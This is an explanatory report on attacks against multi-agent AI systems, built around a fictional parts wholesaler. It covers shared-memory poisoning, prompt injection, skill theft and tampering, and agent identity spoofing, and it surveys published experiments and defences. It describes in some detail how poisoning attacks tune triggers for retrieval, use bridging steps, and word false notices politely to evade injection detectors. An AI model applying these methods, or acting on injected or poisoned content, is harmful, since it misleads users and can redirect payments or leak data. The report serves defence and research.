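# Shared-state poisoning, skill theft and identity spoofing in multi-agent AI systems: how the attacks work and how to defend against them

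## What agents share, and the three kinds of attack

A multi-agent AI system is a group of software agents, each running on a language model, that divide a job among themselves. In a purchasing department, one agent might read the incoming mail, another look up facts about suppliers, another approve invoices and another pay them. The agents share records that they read and write, reusable sets of instructions that developers call skills, and messages that they act on. An attacker can plant false entries in the records, tamper with a skill or steal one that its owner keeps secret, or pose as an agent that the others trust.

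The subject is new. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the skill format in October 2025. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that within a year several dozen agent products had adopted the format and public marketplaces held hundreds of thousands of skills. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks common software flaws, published its list of the ten main risks for agents in December 2025.

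### How text becomes action

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. On each pass, the surrounding program assembles a context, which is all the text the model receives. The context consists of the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the results of earlier actions, and any documents or stored notes that seem relevant. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, such as a request to open a file or send a payment. If it produces a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again.

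All of this text reaches the model as a single sequence. Special markers separate the system prompt from the user's words and from a fetched web page, and developers train their models to give the operator's words more weight than the page's. But that preference is learned, and nobody can list all its exceptions in advance. By contrast, a program can send a database a command and a customer's typed-in name separately, and the database never executes the name, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separate channel, so a sentence in an invoice that is worded as an order can have the effect of one. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its principal, the person or organisation it acts for.

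EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, required only one email. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a variant in which a message in a thread contains hidden instructions to collect the full conversation and its earlier attachments. When the user later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, it compiles this material and sends it outside the company without the user clicking on anything.

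*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested direct and indirect injection on LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, four open-source toolkits for building agents. The agent had to summarise a project report and had access to a tool for reading a secret file, which it did not need for the task. Direct injection put the hostile instruction in the user's request, while indirect injection hid it in the document and left the request harmless. The researchers logged the tool call and the disclosure of the secret separately. Evaluations of deployed systems should do the same, because an agent can open a file without authorisation and still return a summary that shows no sign of it. Hostile inputs led to unauthorised tool calls, but the model was gpt-4o-mini, which is small and old by the standards of late 2026,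 so the experiments are a poor guide to how often current systems would fail.

Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. Each study defines that goal differently, and the definition can change between tests in the same paper. Lazer and colleagues counted an injection as successful only if the unauthorised effect occurred, but in a test of false memories they scored the agents' answers by similarity of meaning, with a cut-off of 0.62. The percentages from these two tests are therefore not comparable.

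### Shared state, skills and identity

The example here is a fictional wholesaler of machine parts. The firm runs four agents that share one memory. An intake agent reads supplier emails and web pages, a research agent answers questions about suppliers, an approval agent decides whether an invoice is due, and a payment agent sends the money. The firm also sells other companies access to an invoice-checking skill, whose text it keeps hidden, and books freight through a shipping agent run by a logistics company.

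The firm's memory is an example of shared state, which is anything that more than one agent, user or session reads and at least one can write. Such a memory is often a vector database, which stores each text with a numerical representation of its meaning so that an agent can fetch the items closest to its current task. A memory entry is one stored item that an agent may later retrieve into its context. Shared files and message logs are also shared state, as are the summaries, cached results and saved outputs that Sotiropoulos counts among an agent's long-term memory. The toolkits have their own forms of shared state. LangGraph passes a state object from step to step and saves checkpoints of it, AutoGen can save and reload the state of a whole team of agents, and OpenClaw keeps workspaces that persist between sessions.

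Developers like memory because it lets an agent adapt without retraining. Sotiropoulos points out that it also moves risks from a controlled training pipeline into the running system. Far more people can email a company's intake agent than can alter its training data.

Shared memory also tends to lose the record of where its contents came from and whether anyone checked them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a catalogue of threats, gives the example of an agent that checks an account number against the accounts a user owns. A later agent finds the number in the shared conversation without that record and treats it as valid. This example involves no attack, but if an attacker can get an unchecked number into the same conversation, the later agent will treat that as valid too.

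A skill is a reusable package of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it. The package is usually a SKILL.md file, with optional scripts and reference data. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains that skills load in stages. The name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt at startup. If the model selects a skill as relevant, it reads the whole SKILL.md into its context, and it opens other files in the package only when it needs them. It can also run a bundled script without reading it. Loading in stages saves space, but it also puts the skill author's description in the model's context from installation onward, even if the skill is never used.

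Most users get skills from a skill registry, a public site where people find and install them. Earlier ways of extending a model gave authors less freedom. According to Li and colleagues, each ChatGPT plugin in 2023 and 2024 came with a typed list of permitted operations, ran on its provider's servers and passed a mandatory review before publication. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's 2024 standard for connecting models to tools, kept the typed operations but dropped the mandatory review. Skills dropped the typed operations as well. A skill's text consists entirely of instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions hidden among data has nothing to separate. The user approves the package once and the approval persists. The specification also does not require any program to enforce what a skill declares about the resources it needs. Li and colleagues regard these as structural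 properties of the format that better scanning alone will not fix. They seem right about the persistent approval and the unenforced declarations, since a scanner cannot enforce a limit that nobody has declared.

The firm's own invoice-checking product, by contrast, is a hosted skill, which means its files stay with the provider and customers pay for the results. A customer submits an invoice, an agent on the firm's servers loads and applies the skill, and the customer gets a verdict.

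Identity is the least visible thing that agents rely on. When the approval agent receives a message that an invoice is in order, it acts on the message because of who seems to have sent it. In the simplest systems, the only identification is a name. Lazer and colleagues found that LangGraph labels steps and conversation threads, AutoGen gives each agent an explicit identifier, OpenClaw numbers agents and sessions, and LangChain leaves roles to the application's developer. These labels don't necessarily establish a verified identity. Stronger systems require a program to present a credential, such as a password, key or access token, before another program will serve it. A credential shows only that the sender holds it, and the sender may not be its rightful owner.

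Agents from different companies first need a way to find one another. Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, an agent describes itself in an agent card, a machine-readable file that gives its name, abilities and address. The firm would read the shipping agent's card before hiring it. A later section explains what the card's fields contain and who vouches for them. Hiring the agent is a form of delegation, which means giving an agent limited authority to act for another party.

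Lazer and colleagues separate three things that people often group together as "trust". Identity concerns who is asking and whether anyone has verified the claim. Authorisation concerns what that party may do. Trust propagation concerns whether the origin of a request or fact stays visible as it passes between agents. The firm could get the first two right and still fail on the third. If the intake agent copies a request from a stranger's email into a message to the approval agent, the approval agent receives a message from a verified agent that is authorised to send it. Nguyen and colleagues, citing an earlier study, add that a model that resists a malicious command from a human may carry it out when another agent sends it.

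### Three attacks and their near neighbours

Shared-state poisoning means planting content in shared state so that agents that read it later act wrongly. It often starts with a prompt injection and is easily confused with one. An ordinary injection lasts only as long as the context that contains it, so the harm is limited to what the agent does before the session closes. A poisoned entry remains after that, and the agent that acts on it may never have seen the attacker's original message and may be serving a different user weeks later. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes the problem as untrusted input that an agent carries forward. It cites a flaw in the coding agent Claude Code that could turn a routine developer workflow into a persistent injection, which Cisco researchers named MemoryTrap.

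The experiments by Lazer and colleagues show the difference well, although the paper calls both of these tests memory poisoning. In one, the researchers inserted made-up claims into a conversation and watched whether later answers in the same session repeated them; no stored memory existed. In the other, they built a long-term store from 84 clean and 72 false records and put 228 questions to each toolkit. Only the false records would survive a restart. (Nearly as many false records as true ones is a generous allowance for an attacker, and a real outsider would have to manage with far fewer.)

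A poisoned entry can be a plain statement rather than an instruction, such as "This supplier's invoices need no second check." The attack can also work without anyone exceeding their permissions. The intake agent is allowed to write notes, the approval agent is allowed to read them, and the approval agent then approves an invoice it should not have. Lazer and colleagues therefore treat memory poisoning as a separate risk from conventional access-control violations. An audit of permissions can find no problems in a poisoned system.

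Skill theft means obtaining a hidden skill's text, or rebuilding its function, without the owner's permission. Stealing a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, is a different crime. It normally requires breaking into the servers or recruiting an insider, because customers' requests don't need to touch the files that hold the weights. A skill thief needs only an account in good standing. A hidden skill may be a few pages of prose, and the agent has to load it into its context each time it serves a customer, so it can carelessly reveal the text in a reply. A customer can also rebuild the skill without seeing its text, by submitting several hundred invoices and writing a new skill that gives the same verdicts.

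In skill tampering, the publisher attacks the people who install the skill, whereas in skill theft a user attacks the skill's owner. The two need nearly opposite defences, because the buyer of a third-party skill wants to inspect every line, while the owner of a hosted skill wants to keep every line secret.

Identity spoofing means making an agent mistake one party for another. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attacker who registers a fake agent with a copy of a real agent's descriptor, so that other agents send it their coordination messages. Hijacking a correctly identified agent is a different attack. If a hostile web page takes control of the firm's research agent, the agent's messages still carry its own valid credentials and pass every identity check, so better authentication, which stops impostors, does not prevent this attack.

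A third situation looks like both. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant that holds a powerful access token for GitHub, the code-hosting site. During a handover, the token leaks into the context of a less privileged agent, and an attacker's request then leads that agent to publish or delete a private repository. Nobody has forged an identity, but the agent holds authority that nobody meant to give it. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy.

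Real incidents can combine these attacks. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, a poisoned entry in shared memory influences an assistant's verification of a supplier payment. The assistant assures a finance employee that the payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified". The employee trusts this assurance and approves a fraudulent payment.

### Hashes, signatures, provenance and isolation

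Four tools recur in the defences against these attacks, and vendors often don't distinguish them clearly. Applying all four to one case helps show how they differ. Someone emails the firm's intake agent, falsely claiming that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent saves the new account number to the shared memory.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation derives from a piece of data. Changing even one character changes the fingerprint, so comparing hashes shows whether the data has been altered. Here the hashes match because nobody has changed the entry since the intake agent wrote it.

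A digital signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key approved an exact sequence of bytes. If the intake agent signs its notes, this note will have a valid signature, because the agent did write it.

Provenance is a record of where an item came from and what anyone has done to it since. A good provenance record shows that the account number came from an email sent from an outside address. This gives the payment agent a reason to hold back, but it helps only if someone kept the record and the software acts on it.

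Isolation restricts what an agent or skill can read, write and reach, with the restrictions enforced outside the model. It limits the harm that can follow if the content or the agent turns out to be hostile. For example, if the payment agent can pay only accounts on a list it cannot edit, the false number in memory does not lead to a payment.

None of the four establishes whether the account number is correct, but a telephone call to the supplier would. A signature on a skill likewise shows only who signed it, and a malicious author can sign a malicious skill.

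Isolation also varies more between products than buyers may expect. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md file runs in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) on Anthropic's API, but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code. Claude Code has since added isolation modes. Skills don't have to state what access they need, so neither users nor auditing tools can tell whether a given sandbox is tight enough.

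### Who can reach the firm's agents

The table sets out what each party can do to the firm in the ordinary course of business, before anyone breaks a rule.

| Party | Write to the shared memory | Supply skills | Address the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a web page or supplier email | Indirectly, whenever the intake agent saves a note on what it has read | No | By email to the intake agent; a web author only through pages it visits |
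| Ordinary user (an employee) | Indirectly, when the research agent saves something from a conversation | No | The research agent |
| Paying customer of the invoice-checking skill | No, as long as the agent that serves customers cannot write there | No | Only the agent that runs the skill |
| Publisher of a skill the firm installs | Indirectly, through instructions or scripts that run with the agent's rights | Yes | No messages, but its text enters the context as instructions |
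| Outside shipping agent | Indirectly, when the firm's agents save its replies | No | Yes, through A2A |
| The firm's own four agents | Directly | No | One another |
| Administrators | Directly | Yes, they choose and install them | All of them |

The upper rows imply five attackers. An author of web content has the weakest position and the one that is easiest to get. This attacker writes a page or an email and waits for the intake agent to come across it. An ordinary user has a login and can talk to the research agent at length, so a dishonest employee might leave entries that colleagues' sessions pick up later. A paying customer wants the hidden skill, and has no route into the payment process and probably no interest in one.

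A skill publisher has the most direct access of the outsiders, because the firm itself installs the publisher's text and code. Li and colleagues report that a coordinated campaign in February 2026 compromised at least 1,184 skills in one large marketplace to steal users' credentials. The last of the five attackers is a compromised partner agent, which here is the real shipping agent, at its real address, under someone else's control.

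Any of the five parties in the table may try spoofing, always to gain the access of a party with more. An email author who can pass for the research agent gains direct write access to the memory, and a stranger with a convincing agent card gets the shipping agent's jobs.

All five work without administrator rights, stolen passwords or prior control of the firm's computers. Lazer and colleagues also assume in their threat model that the attacker has none of these. An intruder who already controls the servers can rewrite the memory file directly, and the firm needs ordinary computer security to prevent that.

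### How far existing frameworks reach

OWASP's agentic list is the one that a buyer or auditor will most often meet. The current edition is still the one that OWASP (2025) released on 9 December 2025 under the title *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*; nothing had replaced it by the start of December 2026. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, name the ten entries, and the short explanations after the names follow Sotiropoulos's slides:

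- ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack: planted text gives the agent a new objective.
- ASI02, Tool Misuse: the agent puts a permitted tool to a harmful use.
- ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse: an agent ends up with more authority than anyone meant it to have.
- ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: a third-party tool, prompt or agent brings hostile behaviour in with it.
- ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution: the agent writes or runs unsafe code in the course of a task.
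- ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning: false material in memory or context steers later decisions.
- ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: an attacker forges, alters or replays what agents send one another.
- ASI08, Cascading Failures: one wrong output sets off harmful actions by agents further along.
- ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: people approve a harmful step because the agent sounds sure of it.
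- ASI10, Rogue Agents: a compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own.

Poisoning the firm's memory falls under ASI06, tampering with a skill under ASI04, and spoofing mostly under ASI07, though misuse of credentials falls under ASI03. Some material follows a release candidate and calls ASI06 "Memory & Context Injection".

Skill theft has no entry of its own. The closest entry is System Prompt Leakage, on OWASP's separate 2025 list for language-model applications, but it covers disclosing text, not rebuilding a function from its results. *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10*, by Huang, Sheriff and colleagues, is a list devoted to skills that starts with malicious skills and ends with the reuse of skills across platforms. It is best treated as a draft because OWASP (2026) classes it as an incubator project, and its version number is 1.0-2026 on the project page but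 0.5 in the PDF.

Nguyen and colleagues published a wider comparison of sixteen security frameworks in March 2026, in response to a request for information from the US standards institute NIST. They used generative AI to draft about 1,700 candidate threats from a description of multi-agent systems, had a certified specialist review them, and arrived at 193 main threats in nine categories. The categories include memory poisoning, and identity and provenance. They then scored each framework on every threat, using a three-point scale. OWASP's agentic work had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office scored highest for the development and operation of systems, rather than their design. Five threats received no coverage from any framework.

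The overall leader's score of 65.3% is hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. The two claims would be consistent if the percentage is an average score divided by a maximum of 3. Then 65.3% would mean an average of 1.96, just under the study's expected minimum of 2, and a framework with the lowest mark of 1 on every threat would still score 33%. The averages for the two weakest categories, 1.231 for non-determinism and 1.340 for data leakage, look like marks on such a scale. This is an inference, but on any reading 65.3% is not the share of threats that a firm has dealt with once it has worked through OWASP's list. And since a language model proposed the threats, their number depends as much on how finely it divided them as on the dangers themselves.

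The comparison is more useful for its findings on individual frameworks, because each covers a different area. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the poisoning of retrieval stores and impersonation, with case studies, but does not prescribe how to monitor for them. The data-security guidance that the US National Security Agency and its partners issued in May 2025 recommends hashes, digital signatures and a signed provenance ledger for the data sets behind a model, but does not cover attacks on running agents. The Cisco A2A Scanner scored above the baseline in 28 areas and received the top mark in one, the security of agent cards. The firm could adopt all three and still have no rule for what its intake agent may write into memory.

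## How shared memory is poisoned

The email that falsely claims a supplier has changed banks starts an attack with five stages, and the attack can fail at any of them. An agent writes the false claim to shared memory, the entry stays there, an agent retrieves it, that agent acts on it, and the false claim spreads to other agents or users.

### One false entry, from email to payment

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways in which agents write to long-term memory. An agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something. It may follow a standing policy in its system prompt, often one as vague as saving whatever seems relevant. It may summarize a long session when the context fills up or the session ends, a process developers call compaction. Or it may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, which a later section covers.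 The attacker has to give an instruction only in the first case. In the other three, the model decides what to keep. A purchasing agent ought to keep a regular supplier's new account number, so it may save a false one without being told to.

The entry then has to survive as the memory software merges similar entries, updates old ones and drops those that seem unimportant. Any of these operations could delete or garble the account number, but they may offer little protection against a carefully worded entry. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted an entry of their own design and then ran 40 rounds of harmless conversation through the memory. The attack still worked in at least 90% of tests, whether the software was merging, updating or forgetting.

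The false entry has no effect until an agent retrieves it. Some weeks later, the payment agent prepares a transfer and searches the memory for the supplier's name. The search returns only the few entries closest in meaning to the query, so the false entry must rank high enough among the genuine notes about that supplier to be included. Some agents load their memory without searching it. According to Dash and colleagues, the open-source agent Hermes copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw looks in memory only if the model calls a search tool.

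The payment agent may still not act on the false account number it finds. It might see the old number next to the new one and ask a person which is right. If it does use the false number, it may save a note that it has paid the supplier at that account. The approval agent can later read this note as confirmation, because the memory now holds two matching entries, both written by the firm's own agents.

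Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the false content is in the store, whereas Wang and colleagues count it only if the agent's final answer follows that content. A 60% success rate by the first measure can therefore represent a smaller danger than a 40% rate by the second.

### What the attacker needs

AgentPoison, which Zhaorun Chen and colleagues published in 2024, assumes that the attacker can write to the database directly. The attacker optimises a short string of words, called a trigger, so that any query containing it retrieves the poisoned entry. Queries without the trigger don't retrieve the entry. Anyone with that much access to the firm's memory could overwrite the supplier's real account number, so AgentPoison is of little use for judging the risk from outsiders. Later research has continued to use triggers without assuming direct access.

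An attacker needs only an ordinary user account to carry out MINJA (Memory Injection Attack), which Shen Dong and colleagues introduced in 2025. For *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) reran the attack on an agent that answers clinicians' questions from health records. The agent saves each question with its answer, and when a new question arrives, it retrieves the most similar past questions and answers as examples. The doctors and nurses who use the agent share one memory, because one person's question may help another.

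Suppose an attacker wants questions about one patient to return another patient's records. The attacker asks an ordinary question about the first patient and adds a plausible reason for looking under the second patient's number. These additions, called bridging steps, lead the agent to make the false connection in its own reasoning. An "indication prompt" marks the exchange as worth remembering. The attacker then repeats the question with less of the explanation each time, so the stored examples come to resemble a question an honest colleague would ask but still lead to the wrong patient. When a colleague asks that question, the agent retrieves one of these examples and copies its method. Sunil and colleagues report that the original MINJA experiments achieved injection rates above 95% and attack success above 70% on most data sets.

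An attacker with no account can still poison memory through content that the agent reads and saves by itself. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested this route in *When Agents Remember Too Much* with an attack called GhostWriter, which arrives as an email or a calendar invitation. In one example, the attacker sends a message saying that a colleague's email address has changed. The agent stores the new address, and when its user later asks it to write to the colleague, the email goes to the attacker. The attacker never sees the memory, but can reword the message before sending it so that it is closer in meaning to the request that should retrieve it.

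They ran 16 such scenarios against five memory designs, each with four language models, and repeated each scenario five times. Every agent started with memories of a simulated working week. About 98% of the false messages got into memory, and the average activation rate, meaning how often the agent then behaved as the attacker wanted, was about 60%. The storage rate was high partly because most of the designs keep nearly everything they process. Only the two that rewrite their input before saving it, Mem0 and ExpeL, lost any false messages. ExpeL was also the hardest to mislead, with activation rates between 28% and 63%, because it treats its memories as examples of past attempts rather than established facts.

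Much of this worked without anything that reads like an order. Torres and colleagues wrote each message in two versions, a commanding one and a polite one that only described a false situation. A language model they asked to detect prompt injection caught 85% of the commanding messages but only 6% of the polite ones. The false bank notice sent to the firm is of the polite kind.

### Why sharing makes it worse

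In a shared memory, one person's conversation becomes part of another's context, so a false entry can mislead colleagues as well as the person whose conversation it came from. Wang and colleagues point to team assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Tag, where one agent serves everyone in a Slack channel and keeps a lasting record of the channel. Any member, or anyone who has taken over a member's account, can influence what the agent later tells the others. At the firm, a dishonest employee could tell the research agent that a supplier has passed its annual check, and the approval agent might rely on this when a colleague submits that supplier's invoice.

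Storing the text also gives it authority it lacked on arrival. A reader can see that an email came from an unknown address, but a note in the firm's memory saying that the supplier has moved its account looks like any other note by the intake agent. Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, calls this "trust laundering" in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, and describes it as mixing untrusted data with trusted data that agents then share. In Hermes, a stranger's text gains even more authority because the stored entry ends up in the system prompt, among the operator's own instructions.

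MemoryTrap, a Claude Code flaw named by Cisco's researchers, is an example of this promotion in a commercial product. Cisco reports that its researchers compromised the coding agent's memory and that the effects persisted across every project and session, even after the computer restarted. The poisoned memory led the agent to give developers insecure advice. Habler adds that the researchers also influenced trusted instructions outside the memory. Anthropic worked with Cisco on the problem and removed the capability from the system prompt in version 2.1.50.

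MemoryTrap is good evidence that poisoned memory persists, but the evidence that it spreads from one person to another is weaker. Habler says a single poisoned memory can reach other users and background agents. This is plausible given how such systems share context, but he offers no measurement of it. Dash and colleagues exclude memories shared by several users, and Torres and colleagues model an assistant with one user. The firm's arrangement, in which several agents and many employees use a single store, is riskier than the ones these researchers measured.

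### How many false entries lead to an action

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases, and ran it on OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B. They checked whether the false content had reached the memory, then asked a related question in a new session to see whether the entry affected the answer. They report the second rate only for entries that the agent had stored, so the table also includes the product of the two rates, which is the share of all attempts that succeeded at both steps.

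| Form of the false content | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and later followed | Hermes: stored | Hermes: stored and later followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit order to remember | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Order that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| Plain false fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
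| Fake record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |

The plain false fact is the closest match to the firm's bank notice. It got through both steps more than fifty times as often on Hermes as on OpenClaw, although both agents ran on the same model. Hermes saves more freely and gives the model what it has saved without waiting for a search. The figures may understate the danger in one respect, because the researchers labelled the hostile text as untrusted external data in the email, Slack and web tests, and real agents don't always get such a label.

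Many commercial memory systems extract what seem to be the important facts from incoming text, rewrite them and discard the rest. Wang and colleagues found that this protects fairly well against older attacks. They tested three such systems, A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, in the roles of a personal, a medical and a financial assistant, each with 2,000 genuine entries in memory. AgentPoison, an older attack that they adapted to work through conversation, succeeded in 43% to 72% of tests on a store that keeps text verbatim, but in at most 2% on LangMem and Mem0 and 6% to 31% on A-Mem. The extraction step often dropped the trigger as noise, stored it apart from the false content, or reworded it so that later queries no longer matched.

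The paper's own attack, MemPoison, addresses each of these failures. It joins the trigger and the false content in one sentence that makes sense only as a whole, so the software is more likely to keep them together. The trigger resembles the name of a person, place or organisation, because language models tend to copy names unchanged when they rewrite a text. The attacker also tunes the trigger on a local copy of an embedding model, the program that turns text into the numerical representations used for search. The tuning gives all texts that contain the trigger similar representations, far from those of ordinary texts, so the search returns the poisoned entry only for queries that contain the trigger. MemPoison succeeded in 77% to 95% of tests across the three systems, with one planted entry and a single turn of conversation.

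The attack depends heavily on retrieval. In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues also planted the false content without any trigger. The three systems stored it in at least 87% of attempts, but it was never the top search result for the test questions. Attacking the firm would be easier because the supplier's name already works as a trigger. It appears in the false notice, and the payment agent will search for it whenever an invoice comes in.

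The choice of model matters most when information is written to memory. Wang and colleagues also attacked Hermes through its normal chat window, by presenting a harmful medical recommendation as the user's preference. The attack succeeded in 96% to 100% of tests with four of the seven models, 84% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 71% with GPT-5.4, but only 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. When separate memory software wrote the memories and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered from them, the success rate was 88%. Claude was apparently much better at refusing to store the recommendation than at questioning it later. However, harmful medical advice is fairly conspicuous, and the same model would have less reason to refuse to store a new account number.

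*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted entries over longer periods. Its benchmark consists of 155 sequences of tasks covering office work, travel, banking and Slack. Each task takes place in a new session, so earlier tasks can influence later ones only through memory or through changes to the simulated accounts and files. The researchers added one hostile text to the result of a tool call, usually in the first task, and then did not interfere again. They compared five memory systems, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model. In a second round, another model refined the hostile text by trial and error against each system.

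| Memory system | Stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried out the attacker's aim | The same, with refined text | The same, after a long earlier history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
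| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

The first four columns come from sequences within a single domain. For the last column, the researchers mixed tasks from all four domains and first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of unrelated conversation. Four of the systems stored nearly every hostile text but differed widely in what happened next. Graphiti, for example, kept the full record of a session, but its searches returned only short facts about relationships. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the hostile text was not among those facts.

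Even the low percentages in the last column can mean a substantial risk. Memora carried out the attacker's aim in 5.3% of later tasks, but these were spread over many sequences, so 45% of the sequences contained at least one harmful action. One such action may be enough to harm a firm that makes payments.

Yang and colleagues also traced copies of the poison. Depending on the memory system, between 18% and 40% of the later sessions that retrieved any of the poison retrieved at least one copy that the system had made after the original write. With the refined texts, the range rose to between 37% and 63%. When an agent acts on a false entry, it records what it did, and that record then supports the entry. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such memories can make an instruction look like an established requirement. Deleting the original entry would leave these copies in place.

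### Are the attackers realistic?

Torres and colleagues reject the earlier attacks as impractical because AgentPoison requires access to the memory and MINJA requires a conversation with the agent, which on a personal assistant would mean stealing the user's login. The criticism of AgentPoison applies to almost every system, but the criticism of MINJA depends on the agent having only one user. The health-record agent and the firm's research agent each have many users with legitimate accounts, so a dishonest employee would not need to steal a login.

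Sunil and colleagues also found that the attack succeeds less often when the memory already holds correct entries. Starting from an empty memory, they got GPT-4o-mini to use the wrong patient's number in 62% of attempts and Llama 3.1 8B in 53%. When they first added six correct entries, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to about 7% for GPT-4o-mini and to zero for Llama. The correct entries resembled the later question more closely than the poisoned ones did, so the agent retrieved them and followed their example. When the agent retrieved ten memories instead of three, it retrieved more of the poisoned entries, and success rose again to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Llama.

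This experiment was small and used old models. It tested 50 wordings of the attack on one pair of patients and one question, and some of the percentages don't fit 50 attempts. The "injection rate" also seems to change meaning. For GPT-4o-mini it rose from 26% to 100% as the agent retrieved more memories, but retrieving more memories could not raise a count of successful writes. Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to attack in this way. Their results don't show this, because the patient was protected by a pair of correct entries about that patient. Millions of records about other people might not have helped.

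MemoryDojo supports the narrower claim, since a long history of genuine conversation reduced retrieval of poisoned entries and harmful actions in every system. But in MemPoison, the single planted entry was still the top result in more than 95% of tests as the number of genuine records grew from 1,000 to 7,000. The two findings are compatible because a full memory protects against an entry that has to compete with many similar ones, but does much less against an entry built to match a particular query. At the firm, a long-standing supplier with dozens of correct payment notes is better protected than a new one whose first invoice has just arrived, though a false notice of a change may still look like the most recent news about either.

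Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted. Torres and colleagues tested each false entry with a request chosen to match it, and found activation rates of about 60%. Yang and colleagues counted every later task, relevant or not, and with unrefined texts found harmful actions in 8% to 21% of them. The 60% figure is more relevant to the firm's payment process, because every payment to the supplier is a matching request. The lower range is a better guide to how much of the firm's other work a planted instruction might disturb.

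### Attacks outside the laboratory

Published rates come from experiments, and there are few records of real attacks. Dash and colleagues list what they call real-world incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but they don't say whether criminals or security researchers were responsible. MemoryTrap was the work of researchers, who reported it to the manufacturer. Torres and colleagues mention a real attack on an agent, in which hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into giving them access to Instagram accounts, but they cite it as an example of manipulation in general, not of poisoned memory.

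Yang and colleagues cite two reports that come closer. One is a February 2026 post by Microsoft's security researchers, whose title refers to the rise of "AI Recommendation Poisoning" and the manipulation of AI memory for profit. The other is a May 2026 report by the security company Socket on a campaign that distributed a cryptocurrency stealer through 34 software packages. They present both as signs that memory can turn a brief exposure into lasting behaviour, but don't say what part memory played in each case or how many victims there were. The firm therefore has good reason to treat poisoning as a present threat to commercial products, but no basis for estimating how likely it is to be attacked in a given year.

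### False entries without an attacker

A shared memory can also fill with falsehoods that nobody planted. Suppose an employee asks the research agent whether a supplier might waive its late fee. When the agent saves a summary of the conversation, it wrongly records that the supplier waives late fees. A month later the approval agent reads this and rejects a correct invoice from the supplier. The false entry has gone through the same five stages as the fake bank notice, but there is no hostile sender to block and no suspicious wording for a filter to find, and everyone involved had permission for what they did.

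The experiments above don't measure this directly, since each begins with a planted entry, but one suggests that routine maintenance can do considerable damage by itself. When Wang and colleagues let the memory software merge entries during harmless conversation, the agent's accuracy on questions unrelated to the attack fell from 93% after 10 rounds to 81% after 40. They attribute the loss to the summarising model, which blended related details and may have invented others. The planted entry was still in the memory, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of honest errors, and it did not involve several users.

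Entries can also become false over time. Habler warns that companies assume an agent's memory is accurate because it is permanent, even though a stored rule may be out of date. A supplier's old account number was correct when the intake agent saved it, but the entry stays the same when the supplier really does change banks.

An honest error is less likely than an attack to cause a serious loss, because nobody has tuned it to match a query or aimed it at a payment. But honest errors can arise in every conversation that the firm's agents summarise, whereas an attack requires someone to write it. The protection that Sunil and colleagues observed can also reinforce errors. Their agent followed the stored examples closest to the question, which helped because those examples were correct. If several employees have picked up the same mistake from the shared memory and their sessions have saved it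 again, the agent will find several matching entries that are all wrong, and a newly saved correction will have to compete with them.

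## Deciding what may enter shared memory and what agents may do with it

A false entry does harm only after agents have written, retrieved and acted on it, and the firm can intervene at each of these points. The firm's software should label every entry with its source and writer, decide whether to store it, check it again when an agent retrieves it, and limit what agents may do based on it. The labels come first because the later steps depend on them. The limit on actions matters most to the payment process, since it can still prevent a loss when a false entry has passed every earlier check.

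### What a provenance record must contain

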